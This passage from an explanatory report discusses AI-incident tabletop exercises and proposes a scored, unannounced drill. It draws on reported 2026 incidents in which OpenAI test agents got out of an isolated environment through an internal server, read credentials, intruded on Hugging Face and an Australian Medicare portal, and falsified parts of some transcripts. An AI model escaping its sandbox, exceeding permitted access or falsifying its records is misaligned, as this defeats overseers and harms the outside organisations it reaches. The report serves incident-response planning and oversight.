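His framework deliberately leaves out detecting and verifying an incident. This keeps the subject manageable, but RAND's players had great trouble with that part. Their response depended on who or what had attacked, and choosing between a circuit-breaker and escalation likewise depends on knowing the kind of incident. Planners who based a scenario on the framework alone might give players the diagnosis at the start, as the predictable drills for airline pilots did.

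Zhang and colleagues' own proposal is for China, whose emergency law divides disaster management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee issued guidelines that apply the same four phases to generative AI and set out four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies, computing providers and government agencies hold regular tabletop exercises based on past incidents and near misses. They place these exercises in the recovery phase, to keep lessons from being forgotten.

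Scenarios taken from real incidents are believable, and the planners already know how events unfolded. But they leave out anything worse than past incidents, and the paper is mainly about catastrophes that have not happened yet. This omission partly reflects the paper's priorities, since Zhang and colleagues compare their interest more to fire-resistant building codes than to fire escapes. Regulators who adopted the proposal could also add exercises to the prevention phase, using invented accidents that go beyond past incidents.

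In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts which AI security work deserves priority. Incident-response frameworks and playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. Sharing information about incidents ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells AI security testing, and they disclose that some of the recommendations could benefit the company.

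The short description of the playbook item covers incident response and reporting, but not rehearsal. A playbook that nobody has tried could prove as hard to use as the emergency procedures at Sandia.

### How the exercises compare

| Exercise | Form | Announced to players | Scored | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, 2024 | Discussion | Yes | No score reported | Two exercises, the second with a draft playbook |
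| RAND, Robot Insurgency | Discussion in assigned roles | Yes | No, notes only | Four times, with different players |
| RAND, Societal Warfare | Discussion in assigned roles | Yes | No, notes only | Seven times |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Discussion in assigned roles | Yes | No score reported | One session reported |
| OpenAI | Discussion | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

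None of these exercises required anyone to shut down a system, and none is known to have started without warning. RAND's repeated games are the strongest part of the record, but they don't show whether practice helps, because each Robot Insurgency game had different players.

Repeating a game also supports only modest claims about how common a concern is. By the calculation used earlier for clean drills, a concern raised in four games out of four supports a claim that at least 47 per cent of similar groups would raise it, and seven out of seven would support a claim of at least 65 per cent. Both figures assume that RAND drew its groups at random, which it did not. These limits matter little if the aim is to find gaps in a plan, because a gap that one group notices is worth checking even if the other groups miss it.

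### When a discussion is enough

Governments have good reasons to begin with discussion. A functional exercise needs a plan for players to follow, and many basic decisions about how to respond to a rogue AI are still open. If nobody has settled which agency is in charge, a functional exercise would mostly show that agencies disagree about it, and a two-hour meeting can show the same thing for much less money. Smith and colleagues also argue that games suit problems whose important factors people don't yet understand. Because players need no preparation, RAND can bring in busy officials and repeat a game with many kinds of people.

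The weakness of discussion is that players only describe what they would do, as with the road closure in the chlorine example. An AI company's managers could agree to cut off an agent's network access without learning that the only engineer who knows how to do it is on a flight. RAND's players also got their information from briefings, while real officials would have to work out whom to ask.

Discussions can also lack a clear purpose. In *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, Hurley quotes security researcher Brian Donohue, who compares some companies' tabletops to Dungeons and Dragons with "no real measurable outcome". A white paper that Hurley cites recommends deciding beforehand what would count as success, such as how quickly players respond and whether they alert the right people. That would improve most tabletops, although response times in a discussion measure only how long people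 took to talk.

Unsettled authority is a much better reason for governments than for AI developers to rehearse incidents only through discussion. Congress may take years to decide who can order a national shutdown. A company can decide this week who may stop its own training run, then call that person at night without warning and time how long a harmless test agent keeps running. Developers therefore have little excuse for relying on discussion alone. Governments can rely on it for now, provided that each tabletop ends with a list of the decisions that still need to be made and the name of someone who has to make them.

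## What a scored AI-incident drill would contain

A developer that times its staff has to decide what response time is fast enough. Two incidents in 2026 provide real response times, and both involved agents OpenAI was running for its own research. In June, an agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, a large group of agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

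### How long the real responses took

OpenAI's August technical report gives times to the minute. Agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and the intrusion lasted until Monday. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

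On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were breaking into the company's own research systems. The next day the staff found Hugging Face credentials in saved files and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it learned that the credentials had already been cancelled. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source about nine days after the first theft of data.

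On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which OpenAI staff traced to agents that were using an internal software server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July a second alert showed that agents had taken over the server, and OpenAI took it offline that day. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not realise that the agents had been communicating, although on-call staff had seen it eight days before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

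Containment was slow too. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, and one solved its test problem three minutes before the shutdown began. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using that family of models was shut down, but they found another copy of the model on 29 July.

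These times come almost entirely from OpenAI. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour on OpenAI's premises. But they write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the company's own investigation was outside their scope and that they did not check OpenAI's report. Hugging Face's notice independently confirms only the victim's side. OpenAI's account is believable because much of it embarrasses the company, but no outsider has published an assessment of how its staff responded.

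The Medicare case is better documented on the government's side, because a minister released almost 100 pages of messages to parliament. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent entered the portal between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September.

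The Australian prime minister put the delay at 84 days, counting from the American date of the breach, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone the gap was just under 83 days, which doesn't affect the criticism. Dividing the delay into stages is more useful, because each stage has a different remedy.

| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| From the first access until OpenAI identified it | About 9 days | Up to 54 days |
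| From then until OpenAI told the organisation affected | Same day | At least 29 days |
| From then until the organisation acted | It had already contained the intrusion | 35 hours to read the email, and 4 more days to take the portal offline |

OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating before giving Australia a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The minister responsible admitted that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI would have passed a drill scored only on whether it sent a notice.

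### Objectives and time limits

A fictional developer tests AI agents around the clock. One night a parcel company calls to report that programs from the developer's network seem to be acting on the parcel company's systems. The night shift has no advance knowledge of the drill.

The controllers run two copies of a harmless program that stands in for the agents. Each copy writes one line a minute to a file on a dummy server until somebody stops it. Evaluators can therefore measure how long the players take to stop the program.

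| Objective | Time limit | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise | 15 minutes | A player declares an incident, states that the developer's own agents may be responsible, and gives it a severity on the developer's scale |
| Stop | 30 minutes | Both copies have stopped, and no new lines appear on the dummy server |
| Notify | 60 minutes | A person with the power to act, at each organisation affected, confirms what the agents accessed, when, and whether they are still active |
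| Preserve evidence | 90 minutes | Players have copied the logs and the agents' records to storage that the agents can't alter, before anybody wipes a machine |

All four clocks start together when the parcel company's call connects, unlike the clocks in the NRC's indicator. A late decision to stop the agents therefore leaves less time for notification.

The 30-minute limit follows a rule that OpenAI adopted after the July incident. Staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company also aims to get the alert to staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem, so an agent could run for an hour after detection before anyone paused it. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the agents took 17,600 actions over four and a half days. At that average rate, an hour's delay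 would allow about 160 more actions.

The other three limits are guesses, which the developer should revise after a few drills. Fifteen minutes for recognition is fairly generous, because the parcel company identifies the developer's network in its first sentence. A harder version of the drill could start with a notice like Hugging Face's public one, which named nobody, and leave the staff to wonder whether their own agents were involved.

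A drill should include the evidence objective, even though it doesn't protect anyone that night. OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face through files that its staff had preserved. Players should also save logs from machines that the agents could not reach, because the agents' own records may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7 per cent of them, though only on a small scale.

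### Injects and impediments

The master scenario events list has six injects. Players receive half of them only if they look in the right place.

| Minute | No. | Inject | Recipient | Expected action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Parcel company calls: programs have been copying its delivery records since midnight | On-call engineer | Declares an incident and looks for the agents |
| On request | 2 | Alert about the same agents from the previous weekend, which a colleague closed as harmless | Anyone who searches old alerts | Connects it with the call and reconsiders the severity |
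| 10 | 3 | "Researcher" calls: this is a routine test, and stopping it would waste a week's work | Incident lead | Stops the test unless the alarm is demonstrably false |
| On request | 4 | Job list shows a second copy of the program under another name | Anyone who checks the list | Stops both copies |
| On request | 5 | Agents' log shows that they also entered a transport authority's website | Anyone who reads the log | Finds a person at the authority and tells them |
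| 45 | 6 | "Engineer" offers to wipe and rebuild the machines | Incident lead | Has the evidence copied first |

The old alert and the second copy imitate what went wrong at OpenAI, and the transport authority stands in for Services Australia, which had noticed nothing. Nothing later in the drill depends on the three hidden injects, so the controllers don't need contingency messages. If the players never read the log, they won't notify the authority and will fail the notification objective.

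Controllers also draw two impediments by lot just before the drill, one from each column. That makes nine possible combinations.

| People | Tools |
|---|---|
| The only person authorised to stop a test is on a flight | The incident team's AI tools run on the affected model, so players have to switch them off |
| The research team's emergency number belongs to someone who has left | The AI tools refuse to analyse the logs, because the logs look like an attempt at hacking |
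| The developer's lawyer can't be reached to approve a message to outsiders | The agents have read the monitoring tool's password, so players can't trust its display |

Each obstacle in the right-hand column has some basis in the July incident. Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to a model it could run on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. It now advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

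A developer's problem could be worse, because its staff probably use its own models for everything. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all use of the internal model that had driven the attack and of models derived from it. Any response tool that ran on one of them would have stopped working too. Leaving the model on would not be much better if it might mislead the people investigating it. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that the outside investigators had to analyse transcripts with a model responsible for some of the bad behaviour. Wijk and colleagues themselves say the AI agents that did much of their analysis were often unreliable.

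The 956 passwords and keys that agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool. The agents don't seem to have used those credentials to hide, but a responder could not have known that at the time.

### Scoring a sample run

Suppose the lot falls on the absent decision-maker and the AI tools that run on the affected model. The night then goes like this:

| Minute | Event |
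|---|---|
| 0 | The on-call engineer takes the parcel company's call |
| 14 | She declares a serious incident and says that the developer's own agents may be responsible |
| 16 | She calls the research director, who doesn't answer |
| 31 | She reaches his deputy, who is unsure whether she is allowed to stop a test |
| 39 | The deputy gives the order |
| 41 | The first copy stops |
| 46 | The incident lead briefs the parcel company, which confirms the details |
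| 52 | Staff reading the log by hand find the visit to the transport authority |
| 55 | They email the authority's public inbox |
| 58 | They find and stop the second copy |
| 84 | They finish copying the evidence, and the engineer may now wipe the machines |
| 120 | The drill ends with no reply from the authority |

The team recognises the incident one minute before the limit and preserves the evidence six minutes before the limit. It stops the agents 28 minutes late and never completes the notification. It scores two out of four.

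An evaluator who accepted the email as a notification would have given 75 per cent. The stricter rule is right, because an unread email does not make the authority's website any safer. The developer needs to settle the rule before the drill, or its managers will argue for the higher figure afterwards.

The line count on the dummy server measures the outcome more directly. The first copy wrote 41 lines after the call and the second wrote 58, for a total of 99. If both had stopped exactly at the limit, the total would have been 60. The developer can compare the actual total with those from later drills even if it changes the pass mark.

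Fifty per cent is almost useless as an estimate of how often the developer would respond well. Even if the four results were independent, two successes in four attempts would be compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 93 per cent. The draw also mattered, because the team might have stopped the first copy 20 minutes sooner with the director at home.

The individual failures are much stronger evidence than the score. The deputy did not know whether she could stop a test, and one night is enough to show that the developer's rules had not made this clear to her. The contact list had no phone number for the transport authority, and the normal way of stopping a test left a copy running. The developer can fix all three problems without knowing how often they would cause trouble.

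The times also help the team decide what to correct. The search for somebody with authority took 23 minutes, from minute 16 to minute 39, but a clear rule about who decides would not have been enough. If the engineer had been able to give the order herself at minute 16, the first copy would have stopped at about minute 18. The team needed another 17 minutes to deal with the second copy, so it would have finished at about minute 35 and still failed. It needs both the new rule and a better way to find every copy.

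The developer should then repeat the drill within a few weeks, without notice and with a different shift. The director should be unreachable again, because the developer claims to have fixed that fault, but the controllers should redraw the other impediment. Even one success would show that the fix did not exist only on paper.

### Keeping the drill away from live systems

The test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion was meant to be a safe, controlled exercise. In its first public statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". The agents had no direct internet connection and could only install software through an internal server, which they used to get out. After staff discovered the takeover on 5 July, OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet six minutes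 after midnight UTC.

Blocking known exits is therefore a poor substitute for having no connection. The invented drill tests the staff and doesn't need a capable agent, so it avoids most of the danger by using a simple program that can't look for an exit. A developer that wanted to use a real model for realism should put it on a network with no route to live systems, including through shared servers, and have specialists try to break out before the drill. It should also use dummy passwords, so that any the agent finds won't work elsewhere.

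Someone outside the research team should have the authority to stop the drill on suspicion alone. On 27 June OpenAI's responders knew that agents were misusing the server, and they let the test continue. Their reasons are not public, but people who run a test always have some reason to let it finish. Requiring a pause unless the alarm is clearly false, as OpenAI now does, puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. The controllers should also check before the drill that the stop method works. OpenAI is only now building tools to find and halt tests across the company.

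Arranging a contact at every organisation the drill could affect is harder. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents also used an account on each of four other online services, and nobody could have predicted all four. The developer can at least list every company whose data, software or computers the test uses, and telephone each contact at night to check that someone answers. To reach any other organisation, it needs an agreed route through a national cyber agency. Australia's signals intelligence agency heard about the Medicare breach only on 15 September, five days after OpenAI's email.

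In a realistic drill, staff may also alarm outsiders. A player who looks up and calls the parcel company's real number could set off an actual emergency there, so the controllers should supply the numbers and answer the calls themselves. They also need a code phrase that means "this is real", because the night shift might otherwise mistake a genuine alert during the drill for a scripted inject.

### How far nuclear and chemical practice carries over

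Timed tasks carry over well to AI drills. A developer's computers already record when an alert appeared and when a program stopped, so evaluators have less room to disagree about times than they would in a county emergency centre. They still need to watch people to score the recognition objective, because no log records when the engineer understood what the caller was telling her.

Drills without notice suit AI developers even better than nuclear plants, where a surprise attack exercise could lead to someone being shot. They also seem more necessary for AI developers, since the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at a weekend, the last of them just after 5 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. A drill on a Tuesday afternoon would not have tested how staff respond at such times. Since the intrusion, Hugging Face has changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder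 within minutes on any day of the week.

Outside evaluators are possible, but they have a weaker position than the NRC's inspectors. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models worth roughly $400,000. The company set the scope and could remove non-public information from their report. They disclose that, when editing the report, they considered how to avoid discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future. That concern is understandable when access is voluntary, whereas a nuclear plant can't refuse the next inspection because it disliked the last report.

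Repeat demonstrations carry over to AI drills. A developer can repeat a short drill within weeks, whereas a county may wait two years for its next graded exercise. However, the system may have changed by the second drill. Within hours, OpenAI rebuilt the server that the agents had taken over, and after 20 July it removed the server from the research environment. A June drill that tested how staff monitored that server would have been out of date before the end of summer.

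The biggest difference from a nuclear plant is that AI systems change often, while a plant's pumps and control room stay much the same for years. If a developer changed its systems every month and held a drill every two years, it would test one version in 24. It would do better to repeat the stopping task after each major change and to test things that change slowly, such as who has authority and whom to call, less often.

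A developer also has no fixed set of organisations to rehearse with. A nuclear plant rehearses with the same counties every time, because a release would reach them first. OpenAI's agents, however, reached a company that hosts datasets and a government agency on the other side of the Pacific. Joint exercises can build working relationships with a few likely partners, but most organisations an agent might reach will be hearing from the developer for the first time. The drill should therefore test how well staff work with people they have never dealt with before.

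AI incidents also lack an agreed severity scale. At a nuclear plant, "General Emergency" means the same thing to the operator and the county. Services Australia rated the impact of the Medicare breach as "low", and within two weeks the prime minister had ordered an urgent review of it. Both judgments are defensible, since the agency was considering the data and the prime minister was considering the precedent. Gruetzemacher's three classes cover only catastrophes in which regaining control would be extremely costly, so neither incident would clearly belong on his scale. OpenAI is developing its own severity levels. Until developers share a scale, outsiders can compare their response times but cannot judge whether they classified an incident correctly.

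Chemical and AI incidents differ less clearly in speed. Chemical workers also have only minutes to respond, and in the chlorine example the gas reached the school ten minutes after the leak began. But planners can predict a gas cloud's path from the wind, whereas AI agents can change direction, share what they learn and attack the responders' own tools. Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. He compares his automatic circuit-breakers to the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor without waiting for an operator.

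OpenAI is working on a similar system, which would end a test if the people it alerts don't respond within a short time. A developer with such a system should sometimes run the drill with nobody responding to the alerts, and time how long the program keeps writing lines before it stops.
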